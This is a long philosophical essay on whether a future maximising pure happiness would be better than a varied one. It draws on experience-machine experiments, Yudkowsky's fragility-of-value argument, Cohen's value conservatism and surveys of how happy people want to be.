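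De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice to test whether people refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike change. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door, apologises, and says that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged. If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should now want to be unplugged.

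When De Brigard's scenario gave no details of life outside the machine, 46 per cent of participants chose to stay in it. When it said that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent stayed. When it said that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent stayed. De Brigard put the results down to *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has. Since this would also explain why people turn down Nozick's offer to enter the machine, he concluded that their refusal is not evidence that they value being in touch with reality.

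But the Monaco result is also awkward for hedonists. Life as a rich artist presumably offers more pleasure as well as more reality, yet half the subjects turned it down. Some may have had a good reason to stay, since leaving would mean losing everyone they knew. A woman who stays because she can't bear to lose her husband cares about more than the quality of her experiences, and her attachment to him isn't obviously a bias.

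Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. His subjects read about a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had most of his best experiences, so neither was clearly his status quo. The subjects had to assume that the machine worked perfectly, ignore the effects on his family and friends, and say what would be best for Boris. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, 54.5 per cent of 82 subjects chose the machine. Weijers also gave Nozick's original version to 79 subjects, and only about 16 per cent chose the machine.

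Status quo bias accounts for only part of the difference of nearly 40 percentage points. When Weijers clarified the case to remove irrelevant worries and still asked people to choose for themselves, refusals fell by about 16 points. For example, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 9 per cent of those who refused the 1974 version gave a reason like "getting out every two years would be depressing". A hedonist could share that worry, because it is about how life would feel. The remaining drop, of roughly 24 points, came from asking about a stranger and giving him no single status quo. So on these figures the preference for the status quo explains at most about 24 of the original 84 points of refusal, or less than a third, and more than half of the refusal remained after all the changes.

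Even so, the people who chose the machine for Boris may not have been hedonists about value, because they were judging what was best for him. A parent might prefer that her child have a slightly less happy life devoted to something lasting, either for the child's sake or because she thinks the world is better with such lives in it. Weijers's question leaves out the second kind of reason, but the dispute about the future depends on both.

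The tank may also put people off. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with less disruptive options in *Nozick's experience machine*. About 29 per cent of their subjects would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave similar experiences, and a large majority would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. This second pill would leave them in the real world and better able to act in it, so its popularity fits Nozick's explanation as well as the hedonist's.

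In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that aversion to risk may affect people's choices. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. This example is weak support for the claim that reality doesn't matter, because the other characters in Second Life are mostly controlled by real people, and a friendship formed there is not an illusion.

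The experiments show that Nozick's case is much less decisive than philosophers once thought. When people choose for someone with no settled life to lose, they divide almost evenly. This version is closest to the choice between the bliss future and the varied future, because engineers who create new beings would not be taking anyone out of the real world. Pluralists do better to rely on comparisons like Ross's, which don't involve anyone entering a tank.

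### Whether losing one value could empty the future

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, bases an argument for pluralism on human evolution. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he observes that natural selection favours only the spread of genes. But it has no foresight and could not build animals that worked out how best to spread them. Instead, it produced animals with many separate desires that had tended to help, such as desires for sweet food, sex, company and play. People now want these things for their own sake, and nothing in this history suggests that all these desires are really a desire for pleasure. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky says that he wants to make real scientific discoveries, and that a pill that gave him the joy of discovery would be no substitute.

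In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky asks what would happen if a powerful mind inherited almost all human values but not boredom, meaning the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time, as far into space as it could reach. He compares this to getting nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number right, which doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90 per cent like your friend.

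The comparison depends on how values combine. If ten values simply added up, losing one might cost about a tenth of the total. But they might combine more like a product:

V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₁₀

Then the total is zero if any one of them is zero, however large the others are. Yudkowsky's example suggests that novelty works somewhat like this for many people, since a billion years of the same perfect afternoon seems hardly better than one.

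A hedonist will not accept the example of the repeated afternoon, because a mind without boredom would enjoy each repetition as much as the first. It is another case in which happiness is equal but something else, here variety, is not. It shows people who already value variety how much they could lose, but gives no one else a reason to value it. The warning about fragility also applies to hedonists. If they left consciousness out of their instructions, or took too many shortcuts in building hedonium, they would fill a galaxy with machinery that felt nothing.

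Another reply to the argument from evolution is that complicated motives don't prove complicated values. People are often moved by things they don't value. Someone with Tourette syndrome who swears involuntarily doesn't value swearing, and people who get hooked on gambling often wish they hadn't. So each motive needs some further test, such as whether the person would still endorse it after thinking it over. Conceivably, only happiness would pass. Or many values might pass, but happiness might matter far more than the rest. Human values would then be complex, but a future that kept only happiness would still keep most of what people care about.

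Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the claim that human values are simple is the one that needs evidence. They argue that brains are collections of accidental mechanisms, with no master list of goals headed by pleasure, and that very few of the value systems such mechanisms could produce are simple. This is a reasonable guess about what people would want on reflection. But it can't refute Rawlette, who thinks that goodness is a quality we feel in pleasant experience. If she is right, the other things people want have no final value, however many there are and however sincerely people want them.

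### How a hedonist can explain the intuitions

Hedonists usually explain the other goods by their usefulness for happiness, as Rawlette does with truth-telling and contact with reality. Sidgwick thought common sense praises things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. *Hedonism* calls this doubtful and adds that the match could hold only if one counted all of a thing's consequences. Nobody thinks common sense ranks states of mind, taken by themselves, by how pleasant they are. Ross's comparison already includes the consequences, since he stipulates that the two worlds contain equal total pleasure.

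So the hedonist has to add that our reactions don't reflect the stipulation of equal happiness. All our lives, cruel people have made those around them miserable, and false beliefs have got people hurt. When a philosopher tells us to imagine a vicious world that is just as happy, we may accept the description and still react as if people there would suffer. The experiments on Nozick's machine give this reply some support. People brought in worries that the case was meant to exclude, and many changed their answer when Weijers removed those worries.

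The reply works well for honesty and kindness, which nearly always matter to other people's happiness, but less well for the playgoer and the drunkard. A deep understanding of *King Lear* has few practical uses, and people seem to admire it anyway. A hedonist could say that attention and intelligence are useful in general, but an explanation this loose could account for admiration of almost anything.

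The appeal to habit also undermines the maximalist's own intuitions. Nobody experiences 10³⁸ minds or pleasure without an object in ordinary life. If habit makes people unreliable judges of strange worlds, their intuition that doubling a galaxy of bliss would double its value is unreliable too. A hedonist who trusts introspection about pleasure but attributes every competing judgment to habit needs a reason for the difference, and Rawlette's argument supports only the claim that pleasure is good.

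Moore thought it self-evident that pleasure was not the only good, though he conceded that he couldn't prove it to someone who had thought clearly about the question and disagreed. That seems right. Comparisons like his and Ross's give most people a good reason to be pluralists, because hedonism requires them to give up many firm judgments. But the comparisons can't persuade a hedonist who is willing to give those judgments up. She can also say that her theory is simpler, with one good and one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) reports that Moore and Ross both refused to accept a less accurate theory because it was simpler. Still, simplicity is useful when choosing between two futures, because a pluralist must say how much of one good is worth how much of another.

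### Weighing goods that may have no common scale

Ross tried ranking the goods he recognized, putting virtue first, knowledge second and pleasure last. He thought virtue was infinitely more valuable than pleasure. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, quotes his view that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue".

Ross argued that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure because people habitually see it as their duty to become morally better, but rarely if ever see it as their duty to get pleasure for themselves. Skelton notes that Ross had decided earlier in the same book that there is a duty to pursue one's own pleasure. Even if there were no such duty, this wouldn't make virtue infinitely better. The ranking also has terrible implications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it means that a world full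 of pain is better than a world full of pleasure if the happy world contains one more minor sin. Ross also thought we had a duty to produce as much good as possible, so unless another duty stood in the way, he would have to use every galaxy to produce good motives, which is as single-minded as using every galaxy to produce happiness.

The obvious alternative is an exchange rate. Suppose that value is a weighted sum of happiness, H, and knowledge, K:

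V = aH + bK

Now suppose that each joule yields a fixed amount of one or the other. Whichever contributes more value per joule should then get all of them. If hedonium is anywhere near as efficient as Shulman supposed, the winner will probably be happiness unless b is enormous, and this pluralist will build the bliss future after all. If b is enormous, she will build a galaxy of libraries. She gets a mixture only if the goods combine in some other way, as Moore's organic unities suggest. One simple formula is

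V = √(H × K)

With this formula, she does best by giving half the joules to each good, however efficient hedonium is. Doubling the resources still doubles the value, so she wants the distant galaxies as much as any maximalist does. But the formula also implies that a blissful world with no knowledge is worth nothing, which many pluralists would find as hard to believe as hedonism. Ross's two worlds show only that something besides pleasure counts, so they can't settle which formula is right.

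Perhaps the goods have no common unit, so no formula is right. Ross moved towards this view in *The Foundations of Ethics* (1939), where he held that virtue and pleasure are good in different ways. Virtue deserves admiration, while it is right to take satisfaction in other people's innocent pleasure. Even in his earlier book, the value of a good could depend on what came with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a piece of knowledge was better than pleasure only if it fulfilled a desire for knowledge, which he counted as a virtue.

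Goods without a common unit may still be comparable. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two things can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal. Someone might judge that neither the bliss future nor the varied future is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding one happy day to the bliss future would make it better. But it seems absurd that a single day could settle the matter, so they were not equal. Critics reply that "better" may be vague, or that one future is better and we can't tell which.

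If the futures are on a par, the maximalist is wrong to call the varied future a waste, and the pluralist is also wrong to call the bliss future worse. Either would be a rational choice. Some comparisons would still have a clear answer. A galaxy in agony would be worse than a happy one, even if its inhabitants had slightly more knowledge.

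## The argument for keeping valuable things that already exist

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist. An ideal utilitarian would demolish Venice to build a somewhat better city, and G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher best known for defending socialism, thought this showed the wrong attitude to valuable things. He thought political Conservatives were conserving injustice, and he applied his own small-c conservatism only where justice wasn't at stake.

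Cohen wrote that "valuable things command a certain loyalty". One of his favourite examples was All Souls, his Oxford college, which has customs that a modern research university would drop. He thought the college could be right to keep some of them even if dropping them would improve it. He said much the same about works of art. In his view, someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first as if it mattered only for the beauty it contained.

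Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify replacing something valuable, but he wouldn't say how large. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) quotes a draft in which Cohen asks readers not to expect him to say how much weight his conservative truth should have against other truths.

### Three reasons to keep something

McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* sets out three ideas from Cohen's essay. The one Cohen discusses most is that people can value something as the particular thing it is, and not only for the value it contains. People love their friends this way. Someone who met a stranger with all of a friend's good qualities, and a few more, wouldn't consider the stranger an equally good replacement.

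Cohen also thought that people value some things because they have a special relation to them. He was attached to an old pencil eraser that he didn't consider especially valuable. Nobody else had a reason to care about the eraser, whereas everyone has some reason to want a great painting kept, even people who have never seen it.

The third idea is that people should accept some things as given. Cohen found the wish to master everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane", but said little to defend this view. In its defense, McPherson argues that if people could remake everything to suit themselves, they would have nothing outside their own will to guide their choices, and little reason to prefer one thing to another. McPherson borrows an example from Michael Sandel, who argued that parents who design their children lose the ability to appreciate them as gifts.

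This idea conflicts most directly with the bliss future, which would use nearly everything within reach for a single purpose. It is also the hardest to apply, because smallpox was once as much a given as the oak forests were. McPherson replies that people should affirm the world as a whole while fighting the evils in it. But then they need some other way to tell which givens are evils, and a maximalist may think that unused stars are among them.

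### How large an improvement would be enough

Suppose a bronze statue is worth 10 and a sculptor could melt it down to make one worth 11. Someone who simply maximises value would do it for the gain of 1. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, expresses the conservative rule as a formula. Replace x with y only if

y − x > Δ(x)

where Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets because it already exists. If Δ(x) is 5, a gain of 1 isn't enough, and the sculptor should keep the statue. But if she could make a masterpiece worth 100, the gain would be 90 and the old statue should go.

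Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, suggests a multiplier instead. A conservative might treat a familiar thing as 1.2 times as valuable as it really is. The old statue, worth 10, would then count as 12, so the conservative would keep it over an alternative worth 11 but not over one worth 100. Quigley thinks a multiplier of 3 would be indefensibly conservative, but even this would raise the statue's value only to 30.

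A bias of this size does little to protect existing things from being replaced with hedonium. If a pluralist puts an old city on the same scale as the hedonium that engineers could make from its matter, and judges the hedonium a thousand times better, she would demolish the city whether her multiplier was 1.2 or 3. Cohen's examples involve small improvements, while the maximalist claims to offer an enormous one.

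Bader also shows that the rule gives strange results when one choice follows another. Let Δ be 5 for everything, and suppose the sculptor could turn the statue worth 10 into one worth 13 or one worth 16. Only the second change passes the test. But if she wrongly makes the statue worth 13, it now exists, so the bias favours keeping it. Replacing it with the one worth 16 would gain only 3, so under the rule she should keep the statue she was wrong to make.

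Her view of the past can change too. If her bias adds 5 to the value of anything that already exists, then replacing a statue worth 10 with one worth 11 means losing 15 to gain 11, so she should dread the exchange. Once the new statue exists, it gets the extra 5 too and counts as 16, so the same exchange now looks like a good one.

Cohen also doesn't explain why the bias should apply only to good things. If existing bad things counted as worse than they are, an ugly building worth −10 would count as −15, and replacing it with one worth −12 would seem an improvement. The new building would then count as −17, so replacing it with one worth −15 would also seem an improvement, and the street would keep getting uglier.

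Bader concludes that Cohen went wrong by giving existing things extra value. Cohen objected that maximisers care about the value in things and not about the things themselves, and adding more value doesn't answer that objection. Bader thinks a more promising view is that existing things have a status people must respect. This might also protect the old city from hedonium, because a duty of respect doesn't have to give way whenever the gain is big enough.

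### Why existing things should have a claim

Any version of the view has to explain why an existing thing should have a claim that a possible replacement lacks. Nebel compares three explanations. He calls Cohen's view *existential conservatism*, which holds that if something exists and is valuable for its own sake, there is reason to preserve it. (McPherson uses the same name for the idea of accepting the given.) Nebel agrees with Cohen that people should care about valuable things and not just about their value, but he doubts that this is enough to show they should keep the ones they have. As Quigley notes, Scheffler made a similar point with the example of a painter who cares about particular paintings, not the total amount of beauty, yet prefers making new pictures to keeping old ones.

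Nebel also thinks existential conservatism covers too much. A chalk drawing on a pavement may be valuable for its own sake, but nobody has a reason to make it last for ever. The view also goes wrong when something valuable has just been lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls becomes a Christian rock record label and then gets a chance to change back. Cohen would surely want the old college back, but his principle supports keeping only what exists now, which is the record label.

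*Attitudinal conservatism*, which Nebel attributes to Samuel Scheffler, is the view that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they value. Valuing something partly involves being attached to it, and people can be attached only to what they are acquainted with, which excludes a replacement that doesn't exist yet. This explains why the existing thing has the advantage. It also explains why people might want the old college back, since they don't stop being attached to it when it changes. But Nebel objects that the view covers too little. He doesn't value opera, yet he thinks he has some reason not to let it be destroyed. It is also hard to see, on Scheffler's view, why anybody should preserve a wilderness that no human has ever entered, since nobody is acquainted with it.

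Nebel's own proposal, *object-affecting conservatism*, starts from the idea that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes. People have reason to want things to go well for such an object, and being destroyed is usually bad for it. If a statue is destroyed, for example, creating a replacement does not make up for the loss, because it can't be better for the new statue to exist than never to have existed.

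Basing the argument on what is good or bad for the thing itself avoids most of the earlier problems. Lasting forever may not be good for a chalk drawing if its artist meant it to fade. Pleasant sensations are replaceable because nothing is good or bad for a sensation. Things can go badly for a wilderness even if no one has seen it.

Some may doubt that anything can be good or bad *for* a statue. Nebel thinks chipping a sculpture is bad for it and grinding it up is worse. The narrower reading of his principle covers only sentient beings, so it avoids the question. The step about creation matters more to the dispute about the future. Bramble relied on it too, and maximalists already answer him that a new happy life can improve the world without benefiting anyone. They can say the same of a new statue. Nebel's argument is therefore most persuasive to people who already doubt the total view.

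Quigley adds that Nebel hasn't solved the problem of lost things. Once the record label exists, it may be worth caring about for its own sake too, and the harm to the old college has already happened. Nebel says the college should change back because the label is less worth caring about. But then anyone comparing the two would choose the college, even without any special loyalty to what came first.

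### Whether history is a kind of value

Consequentialists can justify keeping most old things without any bias toward what already exists. Sass explains in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that they can count history as a source of final value, as it seems to be for Princess Diana's dress. The customs of All Souls may be worth more than any reform once one counts their history and their effect on morale. On this approach, people keep the old thing if it has more total value than its replacement and otherwise replace it, so a historic building that is full of asbestos and likely to burn down can be replaced.

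Cohen could insist that in his examples the replacement is worth more even after counting the original's history. The consequentialist can answer that readers don't accept this. When they feel that the old building should stay, they may just be judging it more valuable, even though Cohen has told them to suppose otherwise.

Sass thinks this still leaves a difference between keeping and creating unexplained. Suppose a town could replace its cathedral with a theme park. Many people would keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has neither and must choose which to build. The new cathedral would be very like the one in the first case, and permits would delay the theme park so long that the cathedral would have just as much history by the time the park opened. Here the theme park might be the better choice. If history just added value, it should add as much to the future cathedral as to the existing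 one. Sass illustrates the pattern with numbers: the reason to preserve one thing might have a weight of 98 and the reason to create it a weight of 90, while for another thing both weights are 95.

It is hard to have a clear reaction to the example of a theme park that waits centuries for its permits. Sass has a more natural example, in which the town tears down a war memorial to make room for the park. This seems to insult the dead, whereas never building a memorial may not. Sass explains the difference by saying that people owe respect to their cultural heritage, and that avoiding disrespect matters more than adding to the heritage. A consequentialist could count disrespect as one more bad thing to minimise, but her theory would then lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

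O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, also thinks that Cohen's examples don't favour his view over ordinary theories of value, and offers a case that might. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed but is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for an endless time in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to think that destruction is bad in itself. Quigley grants that some people will share this preference. But Cohen thought that every sane person was conservative to some extent, and someone without this preference would hardly seem insane. A preference this abstract probably isn't what makes people want to keep their homes and colleges.

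### Attachment and contentment

Quigley thinks the explanation is that people grow attached to the houses they live in and the cars they drive, simply by paying attention to them over a long time. Losing these things hurts, and it takes a while to become attached to anything else. So there is a reason to favour a thing that someone is attached to over one that nobody is attached to.

The account covers Cohen's eraser as well as his college. It also explains why people want to restore what they have recently lost, and why this wish fades. It applies to things that have never existed, too. If a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a very different one that was slightly superior, even if she would eventually prefer the second house.

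This alone doesn't show that attachment is good. If losing things hurts, perhaps people should try to become less attached. Quigley answers with Cohen's idea of accepting the given, which he connects with contentment. A man who is always ready to leave his wife for someone with similar but better qualities will probably be less happy than one who accepts the marriage he has. People also can't become content by working out how much striving to give up, because much of the benefit comes from not making such comparisons.

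Quigley concludes that conservatism and maximising value don't conflict. The pain of loss and the benefits of attachment are both reasons to keep existing things, and both count towards the total value. A maximalist could accept all of this, but these reasons disappear when nobody is attached to the old things, or when engineers can create beings who are perfectly content without attachments. Quigley admits that his account leaves open, in principle, whether people should get rid of their conservative tendencies, though he finds it hard to imagine a good case for doing so.

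### Replacing people and what they love

The total view implies that replacing a million people at level 10 with a million at level 11 would improve the world, since the sum would rise from 10 million to 11 million. Utilitarians usually object that such a policy would cause terror and grief, and that nobody could be trusted to carry it out. Those are excellent reasons against it today, but they would not apply to a civilisation that could make the exchange overnight, painlessly and in secret. In that case, a maximalist would have to call the exchange an improvement.

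Nebel's principle explains what is wrong with replacing existing people with new ones. The people who die lose years that would have made their lives better as a whole, while the newcomers are not better off than if they had never existed. Sass similarly notes that the reason to save an existing child seems much stronger than the reason to create another, even if the new child would be more perfect in every way and her parents would love her at least as much.

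But a limited bias like Cohen's seems too weak to protect people. Under the formula that Bader gives, it would be wrong to replace people at level 10 with successors at level 11, but not with successors at level 100. Hardly anyone who condemns the first replacement would approve of the second. The protection people have is more like a right than a bias. According to Bader, Cohen himself distinguished the two because conservatism can require people to save a valuable thing, not just to refrain from destroying it.

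An engineer could also leave everyone alive and change what they care about. Suppose a father worries constantly about his difficult son, and a treatment would painlessly replace his love for the boy with an equal devotion to a pattern of coloured lights that could never disappoint him. He would be happier and get more of what he wanted. On Quigley's account, the main harm in breaking an attachment is the pain, which this treatment prevents. Nebel can object that ending a relationship is bad for the relationship, even if the people in it don't mind. He also points out that nobody would welcome an abrupt end to their pleasure in their children's achievements so that they could enjoy a nice meal even more. Pleasure in a child is a response to that child, and a better pleasure in something else doesn't replace it.

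A conservative can't defend every attachment in this way, because people also become attached to unjust laws and to partners who hurt them. Quigley thinks breaking such attachments is still a harm, though often a necessary one. The conservative has to judge what is worth loving in order to say that the father should keep loving his son and that an abused woman should stop loving her husband. A hedonist would judge both attachments by how much happiness they brought. So the case for leaving the father alone depends partly on the pluralist's claim that a relationship can be valuable apart from how it feels.

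### The survival of humanity

None of this rules out a generation living out its life in peace and leaving the planet to hedonium. To object to that, a conservative needs to value something that outlasts the people now alive, such as humanity itself, which Frick claims has final value. Unlike a statue, humanity survives only by replacing its members, so anyone who accepts his claim has a reason to want new people.

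Scheffler reached a similar conclusion by asking how people would feel if they knew humanity was about to end. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines learning that you will live to an ordinary old age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In a second scenario, everyone becomes infertile, so no one dies early but no one else is ever born. He thinks many activities would come to seem pointless, such as starting research that might take a century. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that people who value things want them to last, and that most of these things need later generations to carry them on.

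Scheffler was predicting how people would react, and some might carry on much as before. A hedonist could also say that the scenarios are terrible only because they would make everyone miserable. But if, as Scheffler suggests, people would be miserable because something they cared about was ending, the hedonist has mistaken a reaction to the loss for the reason it is terrible. They would presumably also be dismayed to learn that beings of pure bliss were going to replace humanity, since those beings would not continue the research or play the music.

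Frick's view leaves a hard question about whether humanity would survive gradual change. If each generation made its children a little happier and a little less interested in anything else, the last generation might be close to hedonium. Yet parents would have had children at every step, and no one would have replaced anybody. The answer depends on which features make humanity valuable.

### Whether this is only status quo bias

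Some of the experience machine studies suggest that people tend to overvalue what they already have, and Cohen may have turned this bias into a principle. People are glad to have their own friends rather than slightly better ones they never met. Perhaps this only shows that affection distorts judgment, though the distortion may be fortunate.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised a way to detect such distortions. Suppose someone says that raising human intelligence would be bad. The test is to ask whether lowering it would also be bad. If he says yes, he is claiming that the present level is better than any nearby level. That would be a surprising coincidence, so he owes an explanation. He might say that evolution has already found the best level, or that any change would be risky. If he has no good explanation, he is probably just favouring the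 status quo.

Some people will say that the costs of changing explain the preference for keeping things as they are, so Bostrom and Ord added a second test. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and threatens to make everyone less intelligent. Doctors prevent this with a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Years later the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they ever were. Should the doctors cancel the gain? Someone who says no seems to accept that the higher level is better, even allowing for the disruption of getting there. He will then struggle to explain why people should not have used the treatment when there was no poison.

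The same story applies to mood. If the poison had made people gloomy, few of them would ask doctors to keep them gloomy after it cleared. So the fact that people are less happy now is a poor objection to making them happier.

But a value conservative doesn't have to claim that the present level of anything is best. She agrees that the statue worth 11 is better than the one worth 10, but she would keep whichever already exists. A maximiser sees this as bias, while she regards it as loyalty. A man might have married someone else if he had met her first, but that gives him no reason to leave his wife. In an earlier paper, *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism About Value* (2015), Nebel argued that favouring the status quo can be rational for this kind of reason.

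This reply seems right. The tests concern quantities such as intelligence, and nobody in the poison story has to destroy a particular thing they value. The tests do more damage to the idea of accepting the given, because what people regard as given is often a quantity, such as the length of a human life. However, the reply shows only that value conservatism is consistent. A critic may accept loyalty to a wife but see no reason to extend it to a lump of bronze. The case for loyalty is strongest for people and their relationships, and weaker for artefacts that nobody is attached to.

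Even if Cohen is right, his argument protects little of the varied future, because most of that future doesn't exist yet. According to Bader, Cohen would extend his bias towards existing things to future things that will exist whatever anyone decides. But cities and sciences in other galaxies will exist only if people choose to create them, and so will hedonium. The bias therefore favours neither, and anyone who prefers the cities and sciences has to argue that they are worth creating. The bias might favour leaving the planets there as they are, if a lifeless planet is worth caring about for its own sake. Nebel is inclined to think we have reason to preserve such places, while Quigley doubts that this has much to do with ordinary conservatism.

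## What people choose when asked about ideal happiness

Both sides appeal to what ordinary people would say. Sidgwick thought a survey of common judgments would support hedonism, while Nozick expected most people to refuse his experience machine. Psychologists and economists have since asked thousands of people simpler questions, such as how happy they would like to be and what they would give up for more happiness. Few of the answers directly concern the distant future, but they show whether people want as much happiness as they can get.

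### How happy people want to be

Economists often assume that people want as much as possible of anything good. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested this in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (2018) by asking people to choose their ideal lives without any practical limits. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine regions, including China, India, Peru, Russia and the United States. The second surveyed 6,874 people in 27 nations and kept 5,650 after excluding those who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check. (The abstract gives the number as 6,239.) Including the inattentive people did not change the conclusions.

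Participants in two studies chose the mix of happiness and sadness they would want in their own lives, on a scale from 0 ("only sadness, no happiness ever") to 100 ("only happiness, no sadness ever"). They rated their ideal levels of pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem in the same way. In both studies, the averages mostly fell between 70 and 80. Fewer than one in ten people in the first study chose 100 for happiness, but more than a third chose it for health, so people weren't just avoiding the end of the scale.

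The researchers expected lower ideals in what they call holistic cultures, those shaped mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They argue that people in these cultures tend to see good and bad experiences as connected and always changing, and to see themselves as part of a larger whole. As predicted, people in holistic cultures averaged 71.76 on the five personal ideals combined in the second study, against 78.18 elsewhere, after adjustments for age, sex, income, education and politics. Their ideals for happiness alone also differed. But the effect was small, and some countries don't fit the pattern. For example, China's unadjusted average of 78.66 was well above Germany's 72.17.

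Hornsey and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the results simply reflect a preference for moderate answers in some Asian countries. First, people in holistic cultures also gave lower figures when they had to write in an ideal IQ or lifespan, with no scale to influence them. Second, the Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by the researchers' definition, had the third and fourth highest personal ideals of the 27 nations. Third, holistic and non-holistic cultures gave similar answers about an ideal society, though a general preference for moderate answers should have affected those too.

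The IQ evidence is weak, because the difference in the second study was only about three points. The difference in desired lifespan was much larger. The median person in holistic cultures wanted to live to 100 if they could stay young forever, compared with 150 elsewhere. But the researchers didn't measure holistic thinking directly, so some other difference between the countries may explain the results.

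The cultural difference matters less to the dispute about the future than what the countries have in common. Even the highest national average in the second study, Mexico's, was only about 84 on the five personal ideals. Political conservatives were no more moderate than liberals, while women, older people and richer people had slightly higher ideals.

### Why people leave room for sadness

Maximalists can accept these results if people think happiness depends on contrast. Someone who believes she couldn't enjoy good times without some bad ones for comparison may pick 75 as the happiest life she thinks a human could have, just as a hedonist would. But engineers who could build minds that didn't need the contrast would have no reason to stop at 75.

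Other people may think that sadness is sometimes the right response. A widow who never grieved for her husband would have a more pleasant time, but many people would think something had gone wrong. This explanation supports pluralism, because it implies that some sadness is worth having even when it adds nothing to anyone's happiness. In comments published by Medical Xpress (2018), Hornsey said that people's ideas of perfection include "both light and dark", which fits either explanation. The participants gave numbers but not reasons, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

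A score of 75 may also mean different things to different people. One person may picture three happy days out of four, while another pictures being fairly cheerful all the time. People may also want different kinds of happiness. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues study *ideal affect*, the feelings people would like to have rather than the ones they do have. According to Hornsey and colleagues, this research has found that Americans want to maximise pleasant feelings more than Chinese people do, especially energetic ones such as excitement. Most of these studies compared only two or three countries. If the difference is real, engineers could not simply ask people which pleasure to fill a galaxy with. A hedonist would say they should find out which feeling is the most pleasant, whatever people are used to wanting.

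The questions about lifespan are closer to the maximalist's concern with totals, because a longer happy life contains more happiness. In the first study, the median person wanted to live to 90 if they aged normally. With a magic pill that gave eternal youth, the median rose to 120, and 29.3 per cent of participants wanted to live for ever. So about seven in ten set a limit even when they could stay young. Some may have expected to get bored or outlive their friends, and a hedonist could share those worries. Others may have felt that 120 good years would be enough, which would apply to a single life the claim that a limited amount of happiness can be enough.

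The study is less informative about whole societies. Participants rated their ideal society on nine scales, which included morality, equality, creativity and crime but not happiness. They also didn't say how many people there should be. Someone who chooses 75 for herself might want ten billion people to live like that, or as many as the stars could support. Hornsey and colleagues call for more research on people's utopian beliefs about society, and suggest that participants may have found a perfect society harder to imagine than a perfect life.

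Even if people clearly said how happy an ideal society would be, their answer would only show what they want. They could still want too little happiness, just as people can want too much money.

### What people would give up happiness for

People can state an ideal without giving anything up, so economists have also asked them to choose between happiness and other things. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, gave 2,699 people in the United States pairs of options. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with only six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The two answers matched 83 per cent of the time. Predicted happiness explained people's choices much better than anything else the researchers measured.

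When people's choices didn't match what they thought would make them happier, they tended to differ in the same direction. Among patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 12 per cent thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while only 1 per cent would do the opposite. Among Cornell University students who expected one option to make them happier, 35 per cent would choose a practical career over following their interests, even though they expected to be less happy. To check that these answers weren't careless, the researchers included a choice between an apple and an orange. Only 5 per cent of students picked the fruit they expected to enjoy less.

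People sometimes knowingly choose less happiness, but not always for something a pluralist would count as a final good. In all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured it more in their choices than in their predictions of happiness. In a scenario about choosing between a concert and a duty, 12 per cent of the Denver patients would go to the concert even though they thought doing their duty would make them happier, while only 7 per cent would do the reverse.

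Apart from a person's own happiness, a sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status best explained people's choices. Purpose and control could be good in themselves. Family happiness is different because a hedonist cares about it too. A maximalist will approve of a father giving up some happiness for his children's as long as they gain more than he loses.

People may choose the better-paid job because they expect money to make them happier in ways they forgot to consider. In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) tried to prevent this by including happiness in the description of each life. They asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of lives. In one pair, the first life was satisfying but lacked the money to get by, and the second had enough money but wasn't satisfying. Other pairs set satisfaction,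 daily happiness or a sense that life was worthwhile against health, family, career or education.

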